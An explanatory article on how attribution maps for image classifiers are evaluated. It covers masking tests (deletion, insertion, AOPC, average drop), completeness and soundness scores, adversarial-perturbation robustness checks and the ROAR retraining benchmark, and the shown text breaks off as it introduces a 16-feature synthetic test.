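# Masked-Image and Adversarial-Robustness Tests of Explanation Methods

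## What explanation methods produce and how a task can score them

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to one prediction of a trained model. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small regions, and people usually view the scores, called an attribution map, as a heat map laid over the image. Engineers use these maps to debug networks, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Masked-image tests and adversarial-robustness tests help determine which maps to trust. A masked-image test hides the high-scoring pixels and runs the classifier again. An adversarial-robustness test measures how small a change to the high-scoring pixels is enough to change the prediction.

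### From an image to a map

A classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns one number for each class in its training data. The network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million labelled photographs, so it returns 1,000 numbers for every image. These raw scores, or logits, can take any value. Most networks then apply a softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, like probabilities. The classifier predicts the class with the highest number. Whether a test tracks scores or probabilities matters, because the probability of "dog" can fall either because the dog score fell or because the cat score rose.

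An attribution map belongs to one model, one image and one class, in the definition that Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues give in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022). A photograph of a dog and a cat therefore has one map for "dog" and another for "cat". Five methods come up constantly in this literature:

- The plain gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues used, is $|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$: how fast the score $S_c$ of class $c$ moves when pixel $x_i$ changes a little.
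- Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image, and multiplies it by how far the pixel's value moved. The scores add up to the difference in output between the two images.
- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.
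- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, takes the coarse feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score, sums them and keeps the positive part. In the networks of the time this gave a grid of only 14 × 14 cells.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adds the features one by one and gives each the average change in the expected output when it joins, over all possible orders. There are far too many orders to compute, so in practice SHAP samples or approximates.

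These methods can disagree badly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would be full agreement. They illustrate how this happens with a one-input model, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ raises the output from 0 to about 0.993, so the input clearly matters. Integrated Gradients attributes the full 0.993 to the input. The plain gradient at $x = 1$ is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened there, which makes the input look nearly irrelevant.

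### Why there is usually no answer key

Looking at two maps is an unreliable way to choose between them, because people often confuse two qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language processing. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their worst case, a judge reads a model's forecast of reoffending alongside a convincing but unfaithful explanation. Looking harder does not help, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation is right would not need the explanation.

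An explanation map can look sensible to a person without showing what the classifier uses. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues point out that a map covering the whole of a handwritten 3 looks sensible but leaves out what separates a 3 from an 8, which is partly the blank space on the left where an 8 has strokes. Hand-drawn outlines of objects have the same problem, because a classifier may rely on the background. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. If the network does use the leaf, a map that stays inside the butterfly's outline is a less accurate explanation.

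Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues granted that the speckle might accurately show which pixels the network relies on, but they suspected that it came from meaningless local variation in the gradient. Their method, SmoothGrad, removes the speckle by averaging. They had no ground truth to score the maps against, so they assessed plausibility instead, inspecting 200 images by eye and judging the smoothed maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

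There is also a deeper reason for the missing key: even complete knowledge of the model does not always fix one right answer. Sarpong and Commey take a model with two inputs that simply multiplies them, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). Measured against a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Neither result is a mistake. They are correct answers to different comparisons, and an answer key would first have to say which comparison the user had in mind. (Researchers can build special cases with a known answer by planting a cue in the training data, but an ordinary network on ordinary photographs has none.)

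### Necessity and sufficiency

The remaining option is to treat the map as a prediction about the classifier's behaviour and check it. Suppose a map marks a set of pixels $S$ as important. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, find that nearly all such checks use two ideas. Disturbing only the pixels in $S$ should change the prediction if they are necessary, and disturbing only the pixels outside $S$ should leave the prediction unchanged if those in $S$ are sufficient.

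A good map need not do well on both. In a photograph of two dogs, either dog may be sufficient for the prediction "dog", but neither is necessary, since the other remains when one is removed. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the difficulty to the assumption, behind tests of this kind, that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. They decline to endorse this assumption, though they report that researchers rely on it.

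To apply either idea, a researcher has to turn a map of scores into a set of pixels, usually by sorting the pixels by score and taking the top $K$. No single $K$ is the right one, so the researcher repeats the measurement for many values and plots the result. The two standard removal orders are MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first). MoRF tests necessity by removing the highest-scoring pixels first, and a good map makes the classifier's score drop sharply early on. LeRF tests sufficiency by removing the lowest-scoring pixels first, and a good map keeps the classifier's score high for as long as possible. Insertion is LeRF run backwards, starting from a blank or blurred image and restoring the most relevant pixels first.

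The area under the curve, or AUC, then condenses the plot into one number. With points $(x_0, y_0), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x$ is the share of pixels disturbed and $y$ the classifier's score, Hsieh and colleagues compute it as

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i + y_{i-1}}{2}\,(x_i - x_{i-1}).$$

In an invented example, a researcher masks 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of an image in MoRF order, and the probability of "dog" goes 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, for an AUC of 0.25. In a random order the probability might go 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, for an AUC of 0.5. A lower AUC is better in MoRF order, but it must be compared with the AUC for a random order, because any classifier's score eventually falls as its input disappears. In LeRF order a higher AUC is better. Some papers, starting with one by Samek and colleagues, report the area above the MoRF curve, so higher values are better there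 too.

Two recent papers used this procedure on Grad-CAM and got different results. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM's order beat random order on both tests across 200 images. Removing pixels gave an AUC of 0.081 against 0.211 for random order, and restoring them gave 0.888 against 0.605. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which studies diseased crop leaves, reports that Grad-CAM's order narrowly beat random order when restoring pixels, 0.932 to 0.902, but did worse when removing them, 0.356 against 0.225. The paper suggests that signs of disease cover the whole leaf, so a classifier can still recognize the disease after losing the marked patch. That may well be right, but removing pixels at random from all over the leaf may also produce images so strange that the network fails on them for reasons unrelated to disease.

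### Two ways to disturb a pixel

That second possibility is a persistent concern about masking. The network needs a number in every position, so a pixel cannot be removed from an image. Masking instead overwrites the pixel with a fill value, such as black, the mean colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the surroundings, which is meant to remove the information it held.

The fill value introduces its own bias. A black fill changes bright pixels a lot but dark pixels hardly at all. Hsieh and colleagues note that explanations optimised for such a test often omit important dark objects, such as a dark dog. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred fills, which makes them less dependent on any one fill but leaves each fill's bias in the average.

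The other problem is distribution shift. A network learns from a certain kind of image, and its behaviour on other kinds is unpredictable. Photographs with black or noisy holes usually differ from the images it learned from. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to earlier masking tests, arguing that the score might drop only because the network had never met such an image in training. They could think of no experiment that separated the altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method as possible causes, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead. Others kept testing but tried to reduce the shift. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels, because each masked pixel moves the image further from normal data.

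An adversarial perturbation avoids the holes altogether. It is a small change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that an optimiser has chosen because it changes the prediction. The standard way to search for one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update rule, here in slightly simplified notation:

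$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The loss $J$ measures how badly the network does on the correct class $y$. At each step, the attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss and moves the pixel a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The prediction may or may not change after some number of steps.

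To test a map this way, Hsieh and colleagues let the attack alter only a chosen set of pixels by resetting the change to every other pixel to zero at each step. If the marked pixels matter, a small perturbation confined to them should be enough to change the prediction (necessity), while a perturbation confined to the unmarked pixels should need to be large (sufficiency). Because PGD is a search, it can miss the smallest perturbation that works, so it gives only an upper bound on the minimum size. Computing the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks.

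Masking and attacking may measure different kinds of importance. Samek and colleagues drew a relevant distinction in 2015, when explaining why gradient maps did poorly in their masking experiments. A gradient identifies pixels where a change in one very particular direction would lower the score, whereas they were testing for regions where almost any change would destroy the prediction. An attack follows the gradient, so it probably favours pixels of the first kind. A map could therefore be right about one kind and wrong about the other.

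### Three things called robustness

These papers use "robustness" in three senses, sometimes within one paragraph. One is the quantity just described, how large a perturbation of a chosen set of pixels must be before the prediction changes. It depends on the classifier, the image and the pixel set, and it serves as a score for the map that picked the set.

A task can also score the stability of the map itself. A researcher changes the image slightly, computes the map again and measures how much it changed. A common measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map over all images within a distance $r$ of the original. A stable map isn't necessarily faithful, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. Instability shows that a map is wrong only under an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that a model which makes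 similar decisions on similar inputs also reasons similarly about them. Smilkov and colleagues found that a network's gradients can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person and receive the same correct label, so an unstable gradient map may still represent the gradient accurately.

The remaining meaning concerns how the network was trained. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes adversarial training as alternating between generating adversarial examples, usually with PGD, and adjusting the network's weights to classify them correctly. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports that networks trained this way also resist a range of other gradient-based attacks, but that the original experiments used networks ten times larger. Such training should raise the perturbation needed for nearly any set of pixels, well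 chosen or not. A higher figure on an adversarially trained network is therefore little evidence of a better map, and comparisons between maps make sense only on the same network.

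## Deletion and insertion: re-scoring masked images with the same model

The simplest masking test re-scores each masked image with the original classifier. It began as pixel flipping, in the 2015 paper that introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the class score backwards through the network and distributes it among the pixels. The pixels in that test were binary, so flipping one was enough to destroy its information. Colour pixels have no opposite state, so Samek and colleagues soon generalised the test to cover them.

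### From pixel flipping to RISE

They divided each photograph into blocks of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the blocks by the map, and overwrote the top 100 one at a time with random colours, which came to 15.7% of the image. Random colours suited their aim of finding regions where almost any change would lower the score. A map's result is the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle.$$

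Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image with $k$ blocks removed, $f$ is the class score, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. Higher values are better.

Samek and colleagues ran this test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, and LRP scored highest on all three. The plain gradient came last, and on the SUN397 scene collection it did worse than a random ranking. With the same classifier, the gradient did better than random order, at least in the early steps, on test images from MIT Places, the collection the classifier had trained on. So a low score can come from running the network on unfamiliar photographs, before any masking starts. All five researchers had also co-written the LRP paper, though they argue that the test does not depend on how LRP works.

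Petsiuk, Das and Saenko's *RISE* (2018) gave the test the form and names that most papers now use. RISE is an attribution method that applies thousands of coarse random masks to the image, runs the classifier on each masked copy, and scores a pixel by the average class probability over the masks that left it visible. To compare RISE with other methods, the paper proposed deletion, which masks pixels in MoRF order with a constant fill, and insertion, which starts from a blurred copy and restores the most relevant pixels first. Both tests run the unchanged classifier after each batch of pixels and use the area under the resulting class-probability curve as the score.

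*Learn to Rank* gives compact formulas. Let $M_k$ be a mask that is 1 at the top $k$ pixels and 0 elsewhere, $I$ the image, $I_0$ the fill, $f_t$ the probability of class $t$, and $\odot$ pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Then

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\big(I \odot (1-M_k) + I_0 \odot M_k\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\big(I \odot M_k + I_0 \odot (1-M_k)\big).$$

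Suppose a researcher splits a photograph of a goldfish into four equal regions. In this invented example, deletion lowers the probability of "goldfish" from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.20 over the four masked images. Insertion raises it from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.80. The trapezoid rule, which also counts the starting point, gives 0.30 for deletion and 0.70 for insertion. The difference between the two calculations disappears as the steps get finer, but with coarse steps it is larger than many of the differences papers report between explanation methods.

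Petsiuk and colleagues tested maps for the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE also led on a second network. Their table has no row for random order, so it's hard to tell whether the 0.015 gap on deletion is large.

They used a blurred canvas for insertion because it has no sharp edges. On a plain canvas, the classifier may report a balloon if the visible region happens to be oval, and blur makes this less likely. For deletion they used a constant colour because they wanted the prediction to fail quickly, and a good classifier can often guess the missing detail in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. A drop in the deletion curve therefore reflects both the loss of information and the disruption that a flat patch causes.

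Researchers also disagree about which of the two measures to trust. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its early steps stay close to a real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one. The paper also found that sharp maps tend to score well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, which would explain why RISE does so well on insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few steps largely determine either score. Some studies run only part of the curve, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists cut-offs at 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels.

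### Average drop

Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) used a single masked image in place of a curve when they introduced Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. They multiplied the image by its map, which keeps high-scoring areas visible and darkens the rest, and measured how much confidence the classifier lost. With $y$ the class score on the full image and $o$ the score on the masked one, the drop for one image is

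$$\frac{\max(0,\; y - o)}{y} \times 100.$$

If the goldfish probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop is 33%. The average drop over ImageNet validation images, where lower is better, was 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM.

The average drop formula does not limit how much of the image a map keeps. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) showed this with Fake-CAM, a dummy map that leaves almost the whole image visible. Its average drop on the network VGG-16 was 0.15%, compared with 26.1% for the best real method tested. Deletion and insertion avoid this failure because they use only the order of the pixels, so the same number of pixels changes at each step for every map. However, they ignore how far apart the pixels' scores are.

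### How researchers use the test in 2026

Papers published in 2026 still routinely report these measures. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, search each image for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output. On a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, their maps averaged 0.822 on insertion and 0.257 on deletion. The standard deviations were 0.147 and 0.169, so the score for any single image is weak evidence about a method. The deletion score cannot be compared with RISE's 0.108 because the two come from different networks.

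In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) checked whether their result depended on the fill. Their attribution method explains VMamba, a network that reads an image as a sequence. They scored maps by the area under the LeRF curve minus the area under the MoRF curve, using logits. With the mean colour as fill, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and its closest rival, MambaLRP, scored 3.88 on the smaller of two networks. On the larger, they scored 3.81 and 3.72. Both differences were statistically significant over 1,000 images.

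Kakati and Puhan then repeated the test with the same maps and a blurred fill. These results supported only the weaker claims that MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on the small network and equivalent to it on the large one. They had tuned both methods with the mean-colour test, so the blurred version is the more independent check. MambaLIFT's lead over Integrated Gradients was much bigger, around 1.0 or more, and remained with the blurred fill. A reader might reasonably trust large gaps on this test but wait for results with another fill before trusting small ones.

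### Pixels that already match the fill

The bias of a black fill against dark objects is one case of a general problem. For a small change, overwriting pixel $i$ with the value $b$ lowers the class score by roughly

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - b).$$

If a pixel already has the fill value $b$, replacing it doesn't lower the score, however heavily the network relies on it. For example, a two-pixel model might compute $f = 2 + x_1 - 2x_2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the first pixel is white snow and the second is a dog's black nose, $f = 3$. A black fill lowers the score by 1 at the snow and by nothing at the nose. A white fill lowers it by nothing at the snow and by 2 at the nose. A mid-grey fill lowers it by 0.5 at the snow and by 1 at the nose. The choice of fill can therefore change which pixel ranking scores best for the same model and image.

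The deletion algorithm of Petsiuk and colleagues sets pixels to 0. If 0 is black, deleting a black dog barely changes the image, so a map that correctly ranks the dog first will score poorly, while one that ranks the surrounding snow first will score well. Their opening example is a photograph of a black sheep that ResNet-50 mistook for a cow, and deletion in black could barely test a map that highlights the sheep. Many networks first subtract the mean colour from their input. A 0 inserted after that step is the mean colour, so deletion could barely test maps that highlight objects of average colour.

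Random colours, as in Samek and colleagues' test, spread this bias around. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, tried to remove it by changing the question. If $r$ is the hidden region and $x_{\setminus r}$ the rest of the image, they want the classifier's average output over everything that could plausibly have been in $r$:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big].$$

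In practice they filled the gap with a generative network. They tested this on 1,533 images by counting how many pixels they had to replace to reduce the class score by a given share. Maps built with generative fills needed fewer pixels than maps built with blur or random colours. They acknowledge that the test favoured their best method because both used the same generative network, but maps built with two other context-based fills also beat the blur and random-colour maps. It is less clear that the filled patch removes the evidence, because a good generative network given a dog's body may well restore the head.

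### Masks that add or destroy evidence

A second problem is that the mask itself would change what the classifier receives even if the fill suited every pixel. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a green patch that hides part of the image but may also look like grass, and so raise the probability of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes.

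Their more worrying example is a photograph that the classifier correctly labelled a tabby cat. They generated a mask that changed the image in ways a person could barely see, and the classifier no longer recognised the cat. The mask had worked as an adversarial perturbation, but anyone reading it as an explanation would conclude that the faint specks it altered were the evidence for "cat".

Chang and colleagues explain why removal tests are especially vulnerable to this. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so a mask can lower the probability of "cat" by raising that of any of the other 999. Raising the probability of one chosen class is harder. They saw more artefacts when they optimised maps to destroy a prediction than when they optimised maps to preserve one, particularly with a mean-colour fill. This counts against the preference for deletion in *Making Sense of Dependence*, because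 although the early steps of deletion stay close to a real image, adversarial perturbations can also be close to one.

A Grad-CAM map is unlikely to hit an adversarial pattern by accident, because it is coarse and was not optimised for the deletion test. The risk is much greater for methods that optimise the test score directly. *Learn to Rank* trains a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores, and on one vision transformer it reached a deletion score of 0.138, against 0.142 for the best competitor. Because training on single pixels was expected to exploit weaknesses of the classifier, it ranks larger blocks, varies the size and position of the grid, and penalises isolated peaks.

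Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested another remedy: they kept training the classifier on masked images and made the mask work against a pool of the classifier's past versions. A pattern that fools one version should then fail on others. In one of their comparisons, the error in locating the main object fell from 35.7% to 33.4%. But they point out that such a map identifies what any classifier of this kind might use, and may be inadequate for explaining a particular classifier.

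Dabkowski and Gal use no fill. They crop the image to the tightest rectangle around the marked region, enlarge the crop and classify it. The score is $\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$, where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ is the class probability, and lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image with $p = 0.8$ scores about −1.16, while the whole image with $p = 0.9$ scores about 0.11. Cropping leaves no holes that could be exploited, but a rectangle fits thin or scattered regions poorly, and enlarging it distorts the object's proportions.

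### Completeness and soundness

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, accept that masks can create evidence for a label and propose to measure how often they do. They compare a map to a proof of the label. They argue that the positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal too. This undermines the usual conclusion that, if the classifier still answers "ship" when only the marked pixels remain, those pixels caused the answer. In one example, the classifier gave a photograph of a bird a probability of at most 0.00001 of being a frog, yet they found a mask that brought the area under the insertion curve for "frog" to 0.71. Because a mask can "prove" a wrong label in this way, a successful proof of the right label is only weak evidence that the marked pixels caused the classifier's answer.

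In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can prove no false one. The corresponding demands on an attribution method are that its maps should support a label when the classifier believes it, and fail to support it otherwise. Let $f$ be the probability of a label on the full image and $g$ the area under the insertion curve for that label, with grey as the fill. The completeness score $\alpha$ and the soundness score $\beta$ are

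$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\max(g, \epsilon_1)}{f},\, 1\right\}, \qquad \beta = \min\left\{\frac{\max(f, \epsilon_2)}{g},\, 1\right\}.$$

The small constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ keep labels with near-zero probability from dominating. Both scores are best at 1. For each image, Gupta and colleagues take the worst value over all labels, then average over images.

They illustrate this with a photograph that the classifier labels "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. They made two sets of maps, one strongly smoothed and one weakly smoothed. For "desk", the insertion areas were 0.65 with strong smoothing and 0.70 with weak smoothing, so both maps support the label and the weakly smoothed one looks slightly better. For "desktop computer", the areas were 0.15 and 0.29. The weakly smoothed map makes that label look more than twice as likely as the classifier's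 own probability for it, and its soundness is only 0.44, compared with about 0.9 for the strongly smoothed map.

The same pattern appeared across 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives some of the results, including those for two control maps that do not depend on the image.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Completeness | Soundness |
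|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Fixed blob at the centre | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| New method, default settings | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New method, weaker smoothing | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| New method, full-resolution masks | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Weaker smoothing and finer masks improve deletion, insertion and completeness but sharply reduce soundness. Researchers had mostly justified smoothing by saying it produces tidier masks, and these results give a better reason for it. Someone who chose settings by insertion alone would have chosen the less sound ones.

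The control maps cast at least as much doubt on the older measures. Random scores beat both the new method at its default settings and two of the five earlier methods on deletion, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that deletion carries little signal on these images. A blob at the centre of every picture matched their method on insertion, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

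Soundness can also be gamed. The method of Phang and colleagues scored 0.84 by returning the same map for every label, so it never produced a map to support a wrong one. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do the same, its soundness jumped too. The score also uses the grey fill and the insertion curve, so it can expose masks that create evidence for a wrong label but does little to expose those that destroy evidence for the right one. Gupta and colleagues recommend it as a sanity check.

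### Cost and the choice of model

Despite these faults, the test is still used, partly because it needs little computation. Kakati and Puhan masked 10% of the pixels at a time in both orders, which takes about 20 runs of the classifier per image. They measured 0.012 seconds per run on a consumer graphics card, so the runs for one image take about a quarter of a second. The test requires no training, whereas tests such as ROAR require training new networks on masked images.

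Those new networks may also rely on different pixels from the original network. Trędowicz and colleagues found that their method's masks for two networks of different designs had a correlation of only about 0.3. Repeated runs on the same network gave 0.83 to 0.87, so random variation in the search doesn't account for the difference. Deletion and insertion test the original model itself, though on kinds of images it wasn't trained on.

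## ROAR: retraining on masked images

Deletion and insertion tests cannot separate the effect of lost evidence from the effect of distribution shift. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to remove the shift by training new classifiers on masked images, a test they called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). In its first large trial, three common attribution methods did worse than a random ranking of the pixels.

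### The procedure

Hooker and colleagues argue that a fill value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way during training. A network trained on a million images with flat grey patches can learn to ignore the patches.

ROAR therefore works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images, and compute an attribution map for every training image and every test image.
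2. In each image, replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the masked training images, and measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results, since two runs on the same data can differ a little.
5. Do all this with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels masked, and compare the accuracies with those for a random ranking.

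A better attribution method should make accuracy fall faster. Because accuracy is measured over the whole test set, ROAR can score an attribution method but not the map of a single image.

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout, on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They compared 18 rankings, including two controls that ignore the network: the random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges. They applied each ranking to all three collections at five masking levels, once removing the top pixels and once keeping them instead, which produced 540 modified datasets. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

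Few later users have done that much retraining. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) runs ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, where its method reduced accuracy to about 30% with half the pixels masked. *TIB* (2026) masks only the top 25% of features and fine-tunes an existing image-and-text model instead of training from scratch. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it explicitly controls for distribution shift.

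### Accuracy with and without retraining

The random ranking gave the clearest evidence that retraining matters. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues masked a random 90% of the pixels without retraining the network, accuracy fell to 0.5%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Networks trained on similarly masked images reached 63.53%.

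So a random tenth of the pixels carries enough information to classify most of the photographs, and most of the original network's near-total failure was not due to missing information. Distribution shift may not explain the whole 63-point gap, though, because the new networks could also have learned to use scattered pixels in ways the original never did.

The same thing happened when images were masked using real attribution maps from gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network). Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, as if all three methods had found the important pixels, but most of it returned after retraining.

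### Which maps beat a random ranking

The table gives ImageNet accuracies for networks trained on a tenth of each image's pixels. The first column of figures is for ROAR, which removes the top 90% and leaves the lowest-ranked tenth. The second is for keep-and-retrain, a variant that leaves the highest-ranked tenth and appears in Hooker and colleagues' appendix.

| Ranking | Lowest-ranked tenth left (lower is better) | Highest-ranked tenth left (higher is better) |
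|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |

In the ROAR column, the three basic methods do worse than both controls. Hooker and colleagues describe them as consistently worse than random at every masking level, but in their own figures Guided Backprop narrowly beat random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were masked. The three methods also scored within four points of each other. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) suggests a possible reason: ROAR either erases a pixel completely or leaves it alone, so different attributions can lead to the same result.

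SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Like SmoothGrad, both compute gradients on 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The two methods give nearly the same result when the average gradient is close to zero, which would explain their similar scores. Ordinary SmoothGrad did badly, although its inventors had judged its maps more coherent by eye. On Food 101, masking the 90% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad left accuracy at 83.14%, compared with 84.54% on unmasked images.

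Maps built from the network's own gradients can do worse than chance. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result on three other image collections in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, and attribute it to the sign of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores are removed last. Those pixels often lie on the object. For example, a pixel that raises the "husky" score by 1 and the "wolf" score by 2 lowers the probability of "husky", so it gets a negative score for that class even though it is evidence of a husky.

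Masking can then make such pixels more informative. Suppose a network treats pointed ears mainly as evidence of a wolf. The ears score positively in wolf photographs, so ROAR masks them there, and negatively in husky photographs, so ROAR leaves them visible. A new network trained on the masked photographs can learn that visible ears mean "husky". Cai and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions.

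The table fits their explanation. If a good signed ranking puts important pixels at both ends, either end should be more useful than a random tenth of the image, and this holds for all three basic methods. The effect is even clearer for SmoothGrad on Food 101, where the top tenth gave 83.30% and the bottom tenth 83.14%. Hooker and colleagues also found that squaring the scores, which discards the sign, moved the basic methods from slightly worse than random to slightly better.

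The sign doesn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better than squaring alone. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, but left the reason to future work. Part of the advantage may come from the shape of the masks, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that merely blurring a map usually improves its ROAR score.

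### Why keep-and-retrain separated the methods poorly

Hooker and colleagues called keep-and-retrain "a poor discriminator between estimators" and concluded that choosing pixels to keep is easier than choosing pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most. On ImageNet, keeping a random tenth of the pixels already gives 63.6% accuracy, and no ranking is likely to exceed the 76.7% of the complete image, so a good method can beat a random ranking by 13 points at most. When the top-ranked pixels are removed instead, a good method can lower accuracy from 63.5% almost to zero.

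Cai and colleagues dispute the verdict, arguing that ROAR seemed to separate the methods so clearly only because Hooker and colleagues compared signed scores with squared scores and variances, and only the signed scores suffer from the sign problem. In Cai and colleagues' keep-and-retrain tests with a tenth of the pixels left, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets. On STL-10 it reached 71.99% accuracy, against 60.42% for the plain gradient and 60.19% for random.

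They take this as a sign that the test works, because in theory Integrated Gradients should beat the other two methods they tried. That is a weak argument for a test meant to check such theories. Still, they have a point about the headline result that gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop are no better than random. This is true when the top pixels are removed in signed order, but not in general. In the original experiments too, all three methods beat random on all three collections when the networks kept the top tenth of pixels.

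### The 16-feature test

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data for which they knew the answer. Each example has 16 features, and the label depends on a hidden number $z$:

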